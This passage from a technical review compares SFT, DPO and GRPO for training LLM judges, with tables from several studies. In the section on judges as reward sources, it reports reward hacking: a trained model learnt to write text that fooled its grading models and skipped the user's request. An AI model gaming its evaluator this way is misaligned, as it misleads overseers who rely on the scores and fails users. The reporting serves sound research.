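$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5}$$

Here $O$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Any correct verdict scores higher than any incorrect one, since a correct verdict with the worst possible reasons scores 0.67 and an incorrect verdict with perfect reasons scores 0.33.

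For each question, GPT-4o wrote three judgments and Qwen3-8B wrote five. If only some were correct, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked judgments became a contrastive pair. If all were correct, the best and worst rationales became a pair if their quality differed by more than 0.25. If all were incorrect, Sun and colleagues dropped the question. About 3,000 of the resulting 8,000 pairs contained two correct verdicts. DeCert can therefore use questions that sorting by verdict alone would discard, and it can reject a correct verdict reached by luck.

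One of these pairs closely resembles the soldiers example. The question asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, and answer B divides where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. Both judgments chose A, but one called B's figure of five minutes factually correct and preferred A mainly for its presentation.

| | Preferred judgment | Rejected judgment |
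|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Decision support | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Overall quality | 0.981 | 0.488 |

Ordinary sorting by verdict would have treated these two judgments as equally good.

#### How reliable the scores are

Sun and colleagues tested the scores by damaging 2,000 judgments. The overall score fell noticeably for 89.5% of the judgments with invented evidence, 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict and 67.4% of those missing key issues. It also fell after two kinds of harmless edit, for 16.5% and 20.5% of the judgments.

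Coverage is the least well-supported score. On 500 examples with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini, the model that lists the important issues, found 29% of the issues that people had marked (recall), and 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs (precision). GPT-4o's recall was little better, at 30%. A judge trained on coverage scores will partly learn GPT-4o-mini's selection of important issues.

#### SFT and DPO in DeCert

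Sun and colleagues trained two models with SFT on about 10,000 of the highest-ranked judgments and then with DPO on the 8,000 pairs. The table gives results in per cent on about 2,000 test questions from HelpSteer3, the human preference dataset that also supplied the training questions. The last column, which is not from the paper, uses the relation between consistency and consistent accuracy given earlier and assumes that every output contained a verdict.

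| | Accuracy, original order | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Accuracy, average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 63.9 | 61.2 | 45.2 | 64.6 |
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.6 | 54.1 | 70.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 73.0 | 74.2 | 60.0 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 65.2 | 67.9 | 53.6 | 69.7 |
| SFT | 68.5 | 68.5 | 53.8 | 69.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 71.5 | 81.4 | 62.9 | 72.2 |

SFT does not appear to have made Qwen3-8B any better at telling which answer was better. Its accuracy rose by 3.3 points in the original order, but its average over both orders stayed the same, so its accuracy must have fallen by about as much in the reversed order. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker, gained nearly 6 points on average from SFT.

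The DPO stage raised both models' average accuracy by about 2.6 points. Consistency rose more, by 6.6 points for Llama and 12.9 for Qwen. None of the training showed a judge the same answers in both orders or rewarded it for consistency.

This comparison is fairer than the one for RISE-Judge, because both stages drew on the same 12,000 questions. But the DPO stage added three passes through the pairs after one pass of SFT, and no judge was given the same amount of further SFT for comparison. GPT-4o also wrote three of every eight candidate judgments. If its judgments usually ranked highest and Qwen3-8B's lowest, DPO could have widened the margin partly by training the judge towards GPT-4o's style.

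DeCert's accuracy rose despite the risk of likelihood displacement. Its same-verdict pairs resemble the pairs of refusals that made chat models refuse less often, and its DPO loss has no SFT term. A likely reason for the rise is that the other 5,000 pairs kept training the verdict. The SFT stage before DPO doesn't explain it, since that stage wouldn't stop DPO from lowering probabilities afterwards.

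#### What the same-verdict pairs added

Sun and colleagues also trained judges on pairs sorted by verdict alone. They compared the rationales with human-written checklists of reasons, using average precision, which is higher when the judge's reasons match the human ones. DeCert's training did not use human reasons.

| | All questions | Multilingual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.206 | 0.229 |
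| Trained without same-verdict pairs | 0.221 | 0.297 |
| Trained with same-verdict pairs | 0.262 | 0.359 |

Across all questions, training without the same-verdict pairs produced only about a quarter of the total improvement. This is the clearest published evidence that pairs sorted by verdict do little to improve a judge's reasons, although it compares two sets of pairs rather than DPO with SFT.

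The same-verdict pairs also raised consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench gain is about 12 of 350 questions, so it could be chance. The RM-Bench gain is more convincing, but it depends on how the three scores are combined. When Sun and colleagues used an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, the RM-Bench result was 43.0%, worse than with no same-verdict pairs. Either the pairs' effect depends heavily on how the reasons are scored, or results vary a lot between training runs.

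Sun and colleagues also tested whether the rationales respond to evidence. They made small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the rationale reflected the change. After DeCert training, the Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. The Qwen judge improved in the same way. The rationales therefore at least depend on what the answers say and aren't just stock criticisms. Sun and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the test doesn't establish that the written reasons produced the verdict.

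### Sensitivity to irrelevant features

DeCert's gain in consistency means that its judges became less sensitive to the order of the answers. In *J4R*, SFT made CompassJudger-7B more sensitive to order and DPO didn't. For all three of these starting models, the judge trained on pairs was more consistent than the one trained only on correct judgments. But training on pairs doesn't remove this sensitivity. When Sun and colleagues tested Con-J on HelpSteer3, its choice changed with the order of the answers on 30.1% of the questions.

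#### Biases in the training labels

A judge can also learn a bias from its labels. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 90% of the training questions. A judge that always picks the longer answer will be right on 90% of those questions, but on only half of the questions where length is unrelated to quality.

Ye and colleagues tested this by injecting two biases into the training data, one that linked preference to an answer's format and one that linked it to length. Con-J resisted both better than a scalar reward model trained on the same preferences. They offer two explanations. The first splits the loss on a judgment into a part for the rationale $r$ and a part for the verdict $v$:

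$$-\log \pi_\theta(r, v \mid x) = -\log \pi_\theta(v \mid r, x) - \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)$$

They argue that the bias is then spread over both parts and affects the verdict less directly, while having to predict a rationale acts as a regulariser, which discourages the model from fitting quirks of the data. The second explanation is that a generative judge keeps the language model's own output layer, so it stays closer to what it learnt in pretraining, whereas a scalar model's new layer starts from random values and can pick up whatever feature predicts the labels.

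The second argument is more convincing than the first. A rationale can be biased as easily as a verdict can. If the labels favour long answers, sorting by verdict will keep rationales that cite thoroughness, and the judge will learn to give thoroughness as its reason for choosing the longer answer.

Neither argument involves rejected judgments. A generative judge trained with SFT also writes rationales and keeps its original output layer, so it should resist bias for the same two reasons. The experiment therefore supports generative judges over scalar ones, but doesn't show whether training on pairs is better than training on correct judgments alone. Pairs could even make the judge more biased when the labels are biased. If DPO learns the labels more effectively than SFT, as Con-J's accuracy suggests, it should also learn their biases more effectively.

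#### Training on biased answers

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a test for twelve biases. To test for deference to authority, for example, they rewrote the worse answer to cite an impressive source. Their main measure, bias sensitivity, is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after such a change.

They also trained a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions whose worse answers had these misleading features. These are flawed answers in the judge's input, not rejected judgments. The first stage was SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o, and the second was GRPO. All figures are percentages:

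| Training | Accuracy, original answers | Accuracy, biased answers | Bias sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| SFT only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO only | 71.7 | 76.5 | 12.7 |
| SFT and GRPO, without biased answers | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| SFT and GRPO | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

Accuracy on the original answers hardly varied, while bias sensitivity fell by more than half, so a developer who measured only that accuracy would have missed the main effect of the training.

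The SFT stage was tiny, which may be why SFT seems unable to reduce bias in the table. It used 100 examples per type of bias, about 1,200 in all. With the published batch size on eight processors, that makes about 19 updates at a peak learning rate of 1 millionth. By the earlier estimate, no parameter could have moved by more than about 10 millionths, compared with 39 millionths in the DPO run that left CompassJudger-7B almost unchanged. SFT did better with more data. Zhou and colleagues also trained the same model with SFT on preference data that included OffsetBias, a set of answers that look good but contain serious errors. Its bias sensitivity fell to 20.5%, matching the result of SFT and GRPO without biased answers. The study did not include a judge trained with DPO.

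The most successful judge may also have overcorrected. It was 5.3 points more accurate on biased answers than on the originals, whereas a judge that ignored the misleading features should score about the same on both. In most of the tests, as in the training data, the worse answer has the misleading feature, so a judge can do well by treating a citation or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer. The rewriting may also have made some of the worse answers easier to spot. A test in which the better answer sometimes had these features would show whether the judge had learnt to ignore them or to penalise them.

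#### Preference for the judge's own answers

Many judges favour answers they wrote themselves. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reduced this preference without human labels, using a method called Genii. Three models each answered about 8,000 ordinary questions and instructions five times. A program compared each answer's meaning with that of the other models' answers, then paired the answer closest to the group with the one furthest from it. The researchers then trained all three models on these pairs with DPO.

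For comparison, they also trained each model with SFT on only the preferred answers from the same pairs. The table shows their average results, in per cent, across five accuracy benchmarks and three self-preference benchmarks. The self-preference score is the share of cases in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one.

| | Accuracy: start | SFT | DPO | Self-preference: start | SFT | DPO |
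|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 39.8 | 56.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 58.1 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 54.2 | 50.6 |

DPO beat SFT on both measures for all three models. SFT lowered accuracy every time and made Gemma's self-preference much worse. This is one of the better matched comparisons of training methods, since DPO and SFT used the same questions and preferred answers.

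The study is weak evidence about contrastive judgments, however, because the models never trained on a judgment. They learnt to answer questions more like the group, and their judging changed as a side effect. The test of self-preference also favours trained models, because the judge's "own" answers came from the model before training. A model that has learnt to write differently is no longer judging its own work. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the trained models gave their old wrong answers a lower probability, and took this as evidence of reduced bias, but one would expect the same of any model whose style had moved away from those answers.

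### Judges as a source of rewards

In the experiment described at the start, the model that Wang and colleagues trained with SFR-Judge's scores had a win rate of 42.48% on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares its answers with a fixed baseline's. Models trained in the same way with scores from two classifier-based reward models had win rates of 39.25% and 40.5%.

With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 2-point lead over the better classifier could be chance. The result shows that a generative judge trained on pairs can supply rewards about as well as a classifier. The comparison didn't include a judge trained with SFT, so it doesn't show whether one would have done worse.

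The model also had little opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes, because it learnt from a fixed set of scored answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and the judge keeps scoring them, so the model can discover and exploit any weakness in the judge (reward hacking).

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this kind of training. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of truth, and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores in three ways:

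- SFT on the scores alone, without rationales;
- SFT on the large model's full reasoning and scores, followed by GRPO;
- GRPO alone, with written reasoning but no examples of the large model's reasoning.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training other models for up to 1,200 steps. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The last column describes how gpt-oss-120b scored the models trained on each judge's rewards.

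| Judge | Agreement | Models' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, SFT on scores | 87.8 | Low, after an early rise |
| 14B, SFT on scores, with scoring guides from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, GRPO alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, GRPO alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, SFT on reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, SFT on reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | High |

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b didn't predict how useful a judge was for training other models. The 14-billion-parameter judge with scoring guides agreed with it best, but the models trained against that judge learnt to get top marks from it while gpt-oss-120b marked them down. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had learnt the large model's reasoning agreed less well with gpt-oss-120b, but the models trained against it scored highly with both.

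The benefit here came from imitating the large model's reasoning. Judges trained on correct verdicts through GRPO alone were exploited in the same way as judges without reasoning, and when GRPO followed SFT on the large model's reasoning, it mainly fixed badly formatted outputs. Judges that imitated reasoning of about 980 tokens produced better results than those that imitated 200 or 43. Even if long rationales dilute the training signal for the verdict, as in the argument for pairs, the dilution did not outweigh their benefit.

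But when Liu, Yu and colleagues read the highest-scoring model's answers, they found that it had learnt to write text that deceived gpt-oss-120b instead of carrying out the user's request. The text also deceived GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% there, above several much stronger models. Changes to the judge's prompt that specifically targeted the trick did not stop it.

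gpt-oss-120b supplied the reasoning that some of the judges learnt to imitate, and it also scored the final models. Those judges may have copied its weaknesses along with its reasoning. A model that learnt to exploit one of these smaller judges would then also have learnt to exploit gpt-oss-120b, which would explain why only the judges that imitated its reasoning led to high scores. This possibility also weakens the evidence from AlpacaEval, which, like Arena-Hard, relies on a language model's verdicts.

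None of these judges was trained with DPO. Rejected judgments could help if they contained the arguments that fool a judge, because DPO would then make the judge less likely to repeat them. But a judge samples its rejected judgments before anyone has trained a model to deceive it, so a fixed set of pairs is unlikely to contain many deceptions that the model learns only after hundreds of training steps.

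## From fixed pairs to reinforcement learning on verdicts

A fixed set of pairs contains only mistakes that some model made before training began. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes new judgments as it trains, so it can learn from the mistakes it makes at each stage. Developers of judges now often use GRPO, the group-based algorithm that Xu and colleagues used in *J4R*. GRPO needs the same labels as contrastive pairs, because a program only has to check each verdict against its label.

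### How GRPO weights a judgment

Each judgment $i$ in the group for a question gets a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. GRPO turns this reward into a weight by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training pushes each judgment's log-probability up or down in proportion to its weight.

Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of the soldiers problem, and six of them correctly choose answer 2. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct judgment gets a weight of 0.25/0.433, or +0.58, and each incorrect one gets −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. The eight weights add up to zero, so each mistake counts three times as much as each correct judgment. Other groups of eight give these weights:

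| Correct judgments | Weight of each correct one | Weight of each incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When every judgment in a group reaches the same verdict, the group contributes nothing to training, just as it would yield no contrastive pair. Like training on fixed pairs, GRPO reinforces lucky guesses. It gives every token in a judgment the same weight, so bad reasons that lead to the right verdict still become more likely.

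Developers often make several updates with one batch of judgments, and after the first update the judge differs slightly from the model that wrote them. GRPO therefore limits how far each batch can move a token's probability. Liu and colleagues, who studied judges as a source of rewards, made four updates per batch. Their version stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 30%, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%. The standard formula also penalises drift from a reference model, but they found this penalty didn't help.

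Rewards can also give partial credit, which suits single ratings. Liu and colleagues' judges gave scores from 0 to 9, and the reward for predicting $\hat{s}$ when the reference score was $s$ was

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

If the reference score is 5 and the judge's four attempts are 5, 4, 4 and 1, their weights are +0.68, +0.53, +0.53 and −1.73. Training then makes the two 4s more likely, whereas sorting by exact match for DPO could put them among the rejected judgments.

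GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number has no effect. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models as judges with GRPO and found that rewarding correct verdicts worked slightly better than also penalising incorrect ones. But if every output has a verdict, each output gets the same weight under both schemes. The common description of the first scheme as using only "positive" rewards is therefore misleading, because the judge still learns from its mistakes.

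If so, the differences between those two judges give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance between training runs. The judge with the added penalty scored 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench, 2.6 lower on RM-Bench and 6.3 lower on FollowBenchEval, a test with 205 pairs.

### Incorrect judgments and fresh judgments

Moving from filtered SFT to GRPO changes two things at once. The judge starts to learn from incorrect judgments, and it starts to learn from new ones. The table separates the two changes:

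| | Judgments written before training | Judgments written during training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | Filtered SFT, as in Con-J's baseline | Repeated filtered SFT, as in FARE |
| Correct and incorrect | DPO, as in Con-J and SFR-Judge | GRPO, or repeated rounds of DPO |

The second column covers methods that differ widely in how often they replace their judgments. FARE generated new judgments for each large batch of questions, while GRPO usually replaces them after a few updates.

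The earlier calculation for a judge's own samples shows what fresh judgments change. Let $P$ again be the judge's chance of being correct on a question. In a large group, correct judgments have a weight of $\sqrt{(1-P)/P}$ and incorrect ones have a weight of $-\sqrt{P/(1-P)}$. The average update is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{P}}\,\nabla_\theta P + \sqrt{\frac{P}{1-P}}\,\nabla_\theta P = \frac{\nabla_\theta P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

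The first term comes from correct judgments and the second from incorrect ones. When $P$ is 0.75, the incorrect judgments supply three-quarters of the push towards the right verdict. This may help explain why training on incorrect solutions alone can work for reasoning models.

SFT and DPO also start in this direction, which doesn't change the wording on average. With stored judgments, this holds only at the first step, but if the judge keeps writing new ones, it stays approximately true throughout training, even for SFT. The argument about shared wording is then much weaker, and the main benefit of the incorrect judgments should be less noise.

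If that is right, repeated SFT should come close to GRPO when there are enough samples, as RAFT++ did in mathematics. None of the experiments below trains a judge with repeated SFT, so they don't test this on judges.

### How much a loss still learns from an example

In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed how strongly a training example continues to affect the judge under each loss as the judge improves. They wrote the gradient of each loss as a "learning signal" multiplied by the gradient of a margin.

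For DPO, the signal is the weight on each pair described earlier, $1 - q$, where $q = \sigma(\beta m)$ and $m$ is the margin. For GRPO, the relevant margin is the log-odds of a correct verdict, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the judge's chance of being correct. Since $\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the average update above becomes a signal of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ multiplied by the gradient of the log-odds. These are the values:

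| $q$ for DPO, $p$ for GRPO | DPO signal | GRPO signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

DPO makes the largest updates on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, while GRPO makes the largest updates on questions where the judge's verdicts are evenly split. But the two columns aren't directly comparable, since $q$ doesn't measure accuracy. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, however easy the question, because the trained model and the reference model are identical when training begins.

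The difference matters most for mislabelled questions. Suppose a question's label is wrong and the judge always gives the correct verdict. Its rewards are all equal, so the judge learns nothing from the question under GRPO. A recipe that uses hints, like Con-J's, would still make a pair, and DPO would push the judge towards the wrong verdict, starting at half the maximum strength.

GRPO also provides a training signal for mastered questions only when averaged over many groups. With groups of 16, the size Qin and colleagues used, a judge that is right 99% of the time will write 16 correct judgments in 85% of groups. Those groups normally contribute nothing, and in the rest, the occasional incorrect judgment gets a very large weight.

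#### How often judgments agree

Qin and colleagues also measured how often a judge's samples disagree, which was only estimated in earlier sections. They had untrained Qwen3 models compare two programs written for the same problem, eight times per pair. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 84.9% of the time on easy problems. If it had been equally accurate on every pair, all eight verdicts would have agreed on about 27% of the pairs, but they agreed on 70%.

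On hard problems, its accuracy was 61.8%, which would imply agreement on about 2%, but the measured share was between 43% and 45%. This is direct evidence that real questions vary widely in difficulty, which makes it more plausible that sampling gave Con-J few pairs from its maths questions.

#### Three preference losses on code

The same group trained judges to choose among candidate programs, using unit tests to determine which programs were correct. They compared DPO with two alternatives. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from individual judgments marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO, Hong and colleagues' method, combines SFT with a penalty on the rejected judgment and has no reference model. These are the percentages of test problems on which each judge chose a working program, before Qin and colleagues applied their own method of weighting the training examples:

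| | All 131 problems | 61 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.7 | 65.6 |
| KTO | 83.2 | 67.2 |
| ORPO | 81.7 | 65.6 |

The judges had little opportunity to differ, because on 63.4% of the problems every candidate worked and on another 13.0% none did. On the remaining 31 problems, KTO chose correctly on 26, and DPO and ORPO on 24 each. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer any one of the three losses.

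These results also can't show whether any of the three judges beats SFT or GRPO, because there was no SFT judge for comparison and the GRPO judge started from Qwen3-1.7B, while these three started from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Averaged over five evaluation runs, the smaller model scored 79.9% untrained, 82.4% after an SFT warm-up and 83.2% after ordinary GRPO. The warm-up accounted for about three-quarters of that gain, and the last 0.8 points equal one problem.

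### SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same questions

Huang, He and colleagues' *Think-J* (2025) is the most useful comparison of the three methods. They first trained each model to judge, using 707 examples with reasons written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and then trained it further on human preferences.

For DPO, the judge wrote one judgment per question. A second model, which they call a critic, then wrote a judgment with the opposite verdict, much as Con-J's hinted prompts do. The SFT judge trained on the correct judgments from these pairs. The table gives average scores on RewardBench:

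| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| SFT on the 707 examples | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| SFT on correct judgments | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| SFT on verdicts without reasons | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| DPO alone | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |

GRPO beat SFT trained only on correct judgments by 9.3 points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen. DPO with an SFT term beat the same baseline by 8.4 and 3.5 points without generating new judgments during training. Most of GRPO's gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from training on incorrect judgments as well, though differences in learning rates could account for some of it.

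For Qwen, however, SFT on bare verdicts did as well as DPO, which suggests that long reasons had diluted the training signal. The same method is risky, because it brought Llama close to chance. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on a different set of preferences, it also scored lower after SFT on bare verdicts (77.0) than after SFT with reasons (79.7).

GRPO's remaining lead over DPO was 0.9 points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so the first difference could easily be chance, and the second is only about two standard errors if the judges' errors were independent. Repeating DPO with new judgments didn't help on these preferences, where Llama scored 83.2, 82.5 and 83.2 over three rounds. On the other set of preferences, its score rose from 77.3 to 78.9, still below the best reported score of 81.1, which must have come from GRPO.

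#### GRPO against two rounds of DPO

Whitehouse and colleagues found a larger advantage for GRPO over DPO, at least for small judges. They trained on the same 22,000 pairs of answers as EvalPlanner, which used two rounds of DPO. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval results are consistent accuracies, and the other three are accuracies with the answers in a single order:

| | 8B: start | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 (GRPO) | 70B: start | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 (GRPO) |
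|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

The smaller DPO judge did well on RewardBench but no better than its starting model on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right. GRPO improved the smaller judge on both. At 70 billion parameters, DPO already worked well, and GRPO scored between 0.5 points lower and 3.9 points higher.

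Both methods use incorrect judgments, so fresh samples are the likeliest cause of the difference, but the recipes also differ in other ways. EvalPlanner's planning step doesn't explain the gap, because a GRPO judge with a similar prompt scored 58.9% on PPE Correctness and 44.3% on JudgeBench. The GRPO judge in the table also saw every pair in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the effect of this with more 8-billion-parameter judges. In this table, accuracy is the average over both orders:

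| PPE Correctness, 8B judges | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Verdict changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner (DPO) | 52.7 | 37.3 | 25.7 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| GRPO, both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| GRPO, reward only if right in both orders | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Even with one order per pair, GRPO was 5.3 points more accurate than DPO. With 12,700 test pairs, a difference that large can't be due to the choice of questions. But the GRPO judge also changed its verdict more often when the order was swapped, so its consistent accuracy was only 1.0 point higher. In *J4R*, by contrast, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from consistency. Rewarding the GRPO judge only when it was right in both orders removed most of the extra inconsistency without changing its ordinary accuracy much.

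In *J4R*, GRPO also improved a judge that had not improved when trained on stored judgments. However, the training method was not the only change, because a teacher wrote the stored judgments, while the judge wrote its own during GRPO.

#### Better formatting

Some of GRPO's gains may come from fewer badly formed outputs rather than better judging. After SFT on a larger model's reasoning, Liu and colleagues' judges produced badly formed outputs, such as endless repetition, 5% to 10% of the time. GRPO reduced this to less than 1%. On a pairwise test that counts such outputs as wrong, a judge that is right on 80% of its readable verdicts would gain about 3 to 7 points from this reduction alone.

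In Think-J, GRPO scored 3.8 points lower for Llama and 11.1 points lower for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model when it did not include a penalty for bad formatting. Whitehouse and colleagues saw no clear benefit from a formatting reward, perhaps because their starting models already followed the format well. Published accuracies rarely separate unreadable outputs from wrong verdicts, so it is hard to tell how often gains come from better formatting.

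### Whether longer reasoning explains the gains

Reinforcement learning is often credited with teaching judges to reason. The most direct comparison with SFT is by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 100,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and tested them on both GPT-4's labels and human ones. The figures are the percentage of verdicts that matched the label:

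| | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GPT-4's labels | 72.3 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| 3B, human labels | 68.5 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| 7B, GPT-4's labels | 76.9 | 82.0 | 83.7 |
| 7B, human labels | 64.0 | 73.6 | 78.3 |

SFT almost matched GRPO on questions like those in training, but scored 7.1 and 4.7 points lower on the others. This may be because the SFT judge learnt to imitate GPT-4's judgments more than to evaluate answers.

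The two kinds of judge also wrote their judgments in different orders. The GRPO judge reasoned first and then gave its scores. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, the SFT judge gave both answers 5 out of 10 and then explained why, so its reasons could not have influenced its scores. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of incorrect judgments, fresh samples and reasoning before the verdict.

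Chen and colleagues' breakdown by subject suggests that reasoning before giving a verdict explains some of the gain. A language model rated how much reasoning each comparison required. GRPO's lead over SFT in F1 score was zero for office software, where 6.7% of comparisons needed reasoning, and 4.5 points for entertainment and media, where 28.7% did. The other three subjects fell roughly on the line between these two, but five groups of 100 to 200 questions are weak evidence.

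Reasoning before the verdict is different from reasoning at length, and the evidence that length helps is poor:

- When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, agreement with human labels stayed at 78.3% and the F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3.
- Huang and colleagues kept only the closing explanation from each of DeepSeek-R1's 707 example judgments. When they kept the long reasoning as well, the Llama judge's final score fell from 84.1 to 78.7 with GRPO and from 83.2 to 81.4 with DPO.
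- Whitehouse and colleagues' pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter one beat a Llama model of the same size that had learnt long reasoning from 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's outputs, by 42.0% to 30.5% on JudgeBench.
- Qin and colleagues' final judge wrote about 1,200 tokens per judgment, compared with 5,700 for the untrained model. When they made it choose without any reasoning, its score fell only from 84.7% to 83.2%, or by two problems.

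Long reasoning may still be worthwhile for mathematics and code. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a judge that, as *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) explains, first derives criteria for a question and then applies them. Its developers built versions from ordinary Qwen chat models and from Qwen models that had learnt to reason from DeepSeek-R1. These are their accuracies on RM-Bench:

| Starting model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
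|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 | 70.2 |
| 7B reasoning model | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| 14B chat model | 75.6 | 75.4 | 60.6 | 93.6 | 76.1 |
| 14B reasoning model | 71.8 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 94.1 | 81.5 |
| 32B chat model | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 | 79.1 |
| 32B reasoning model | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 |

The judges trained from the reasoning models scored 12 to 17 points higher on maths and slightly lower on chat. This fits the results above, since Huang and colleagues trained on general preferences and suggest that one key point usually decides such comparisons. But these are scores for finished judges built from different starting models, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning added or whether SFT or DPO would have done as well.

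### The extra computation

Liu and colleagues report that one pass of SFT took about 10 hours on 8 Nvidia A100 processors. Their reasoning judges needed two or three passes, or 160 to 240 processor-hours. GRPO took about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 processors and produced the best judges after 100 to 200 steps, or 640 to 1,280 processor-hours. GRPO therefore used roughly three to eight times as much processor time as SFT.

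A much smaller judge costs far less. Qin and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter judge with ordinary GRPO in 13.3 hours on two processors.

GRPO doesn't necessarily need more judgments than DPO. For GRPO, Whitehouse and colleagues sampled five judgments for each order of 22,000 pairs, or 220,000 per pass through the data. Con-J's DPO recipe samples eight for each of about 50,000 maths questions, or 400,000 in total. But a developer can store the DPO judgments and reuse them to try several learning rates or values of $\beta$. Every new GRPO run has to generate its own judgments, alternating between slow text generation and training throughout.

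A judge in heavy use can take more compute to run than to train. When Liu and colleagues used their reasoning judges to train other models, they set aside 32 processors just to run the judge. A full run took about 120 hours, or 3,840 processor-hours for the judge alone, at least three times as much as its GRPO training. Shorter reasoning would reduce the compute needed, but in the same study the judges that wrote less reasoning also produced worse models.
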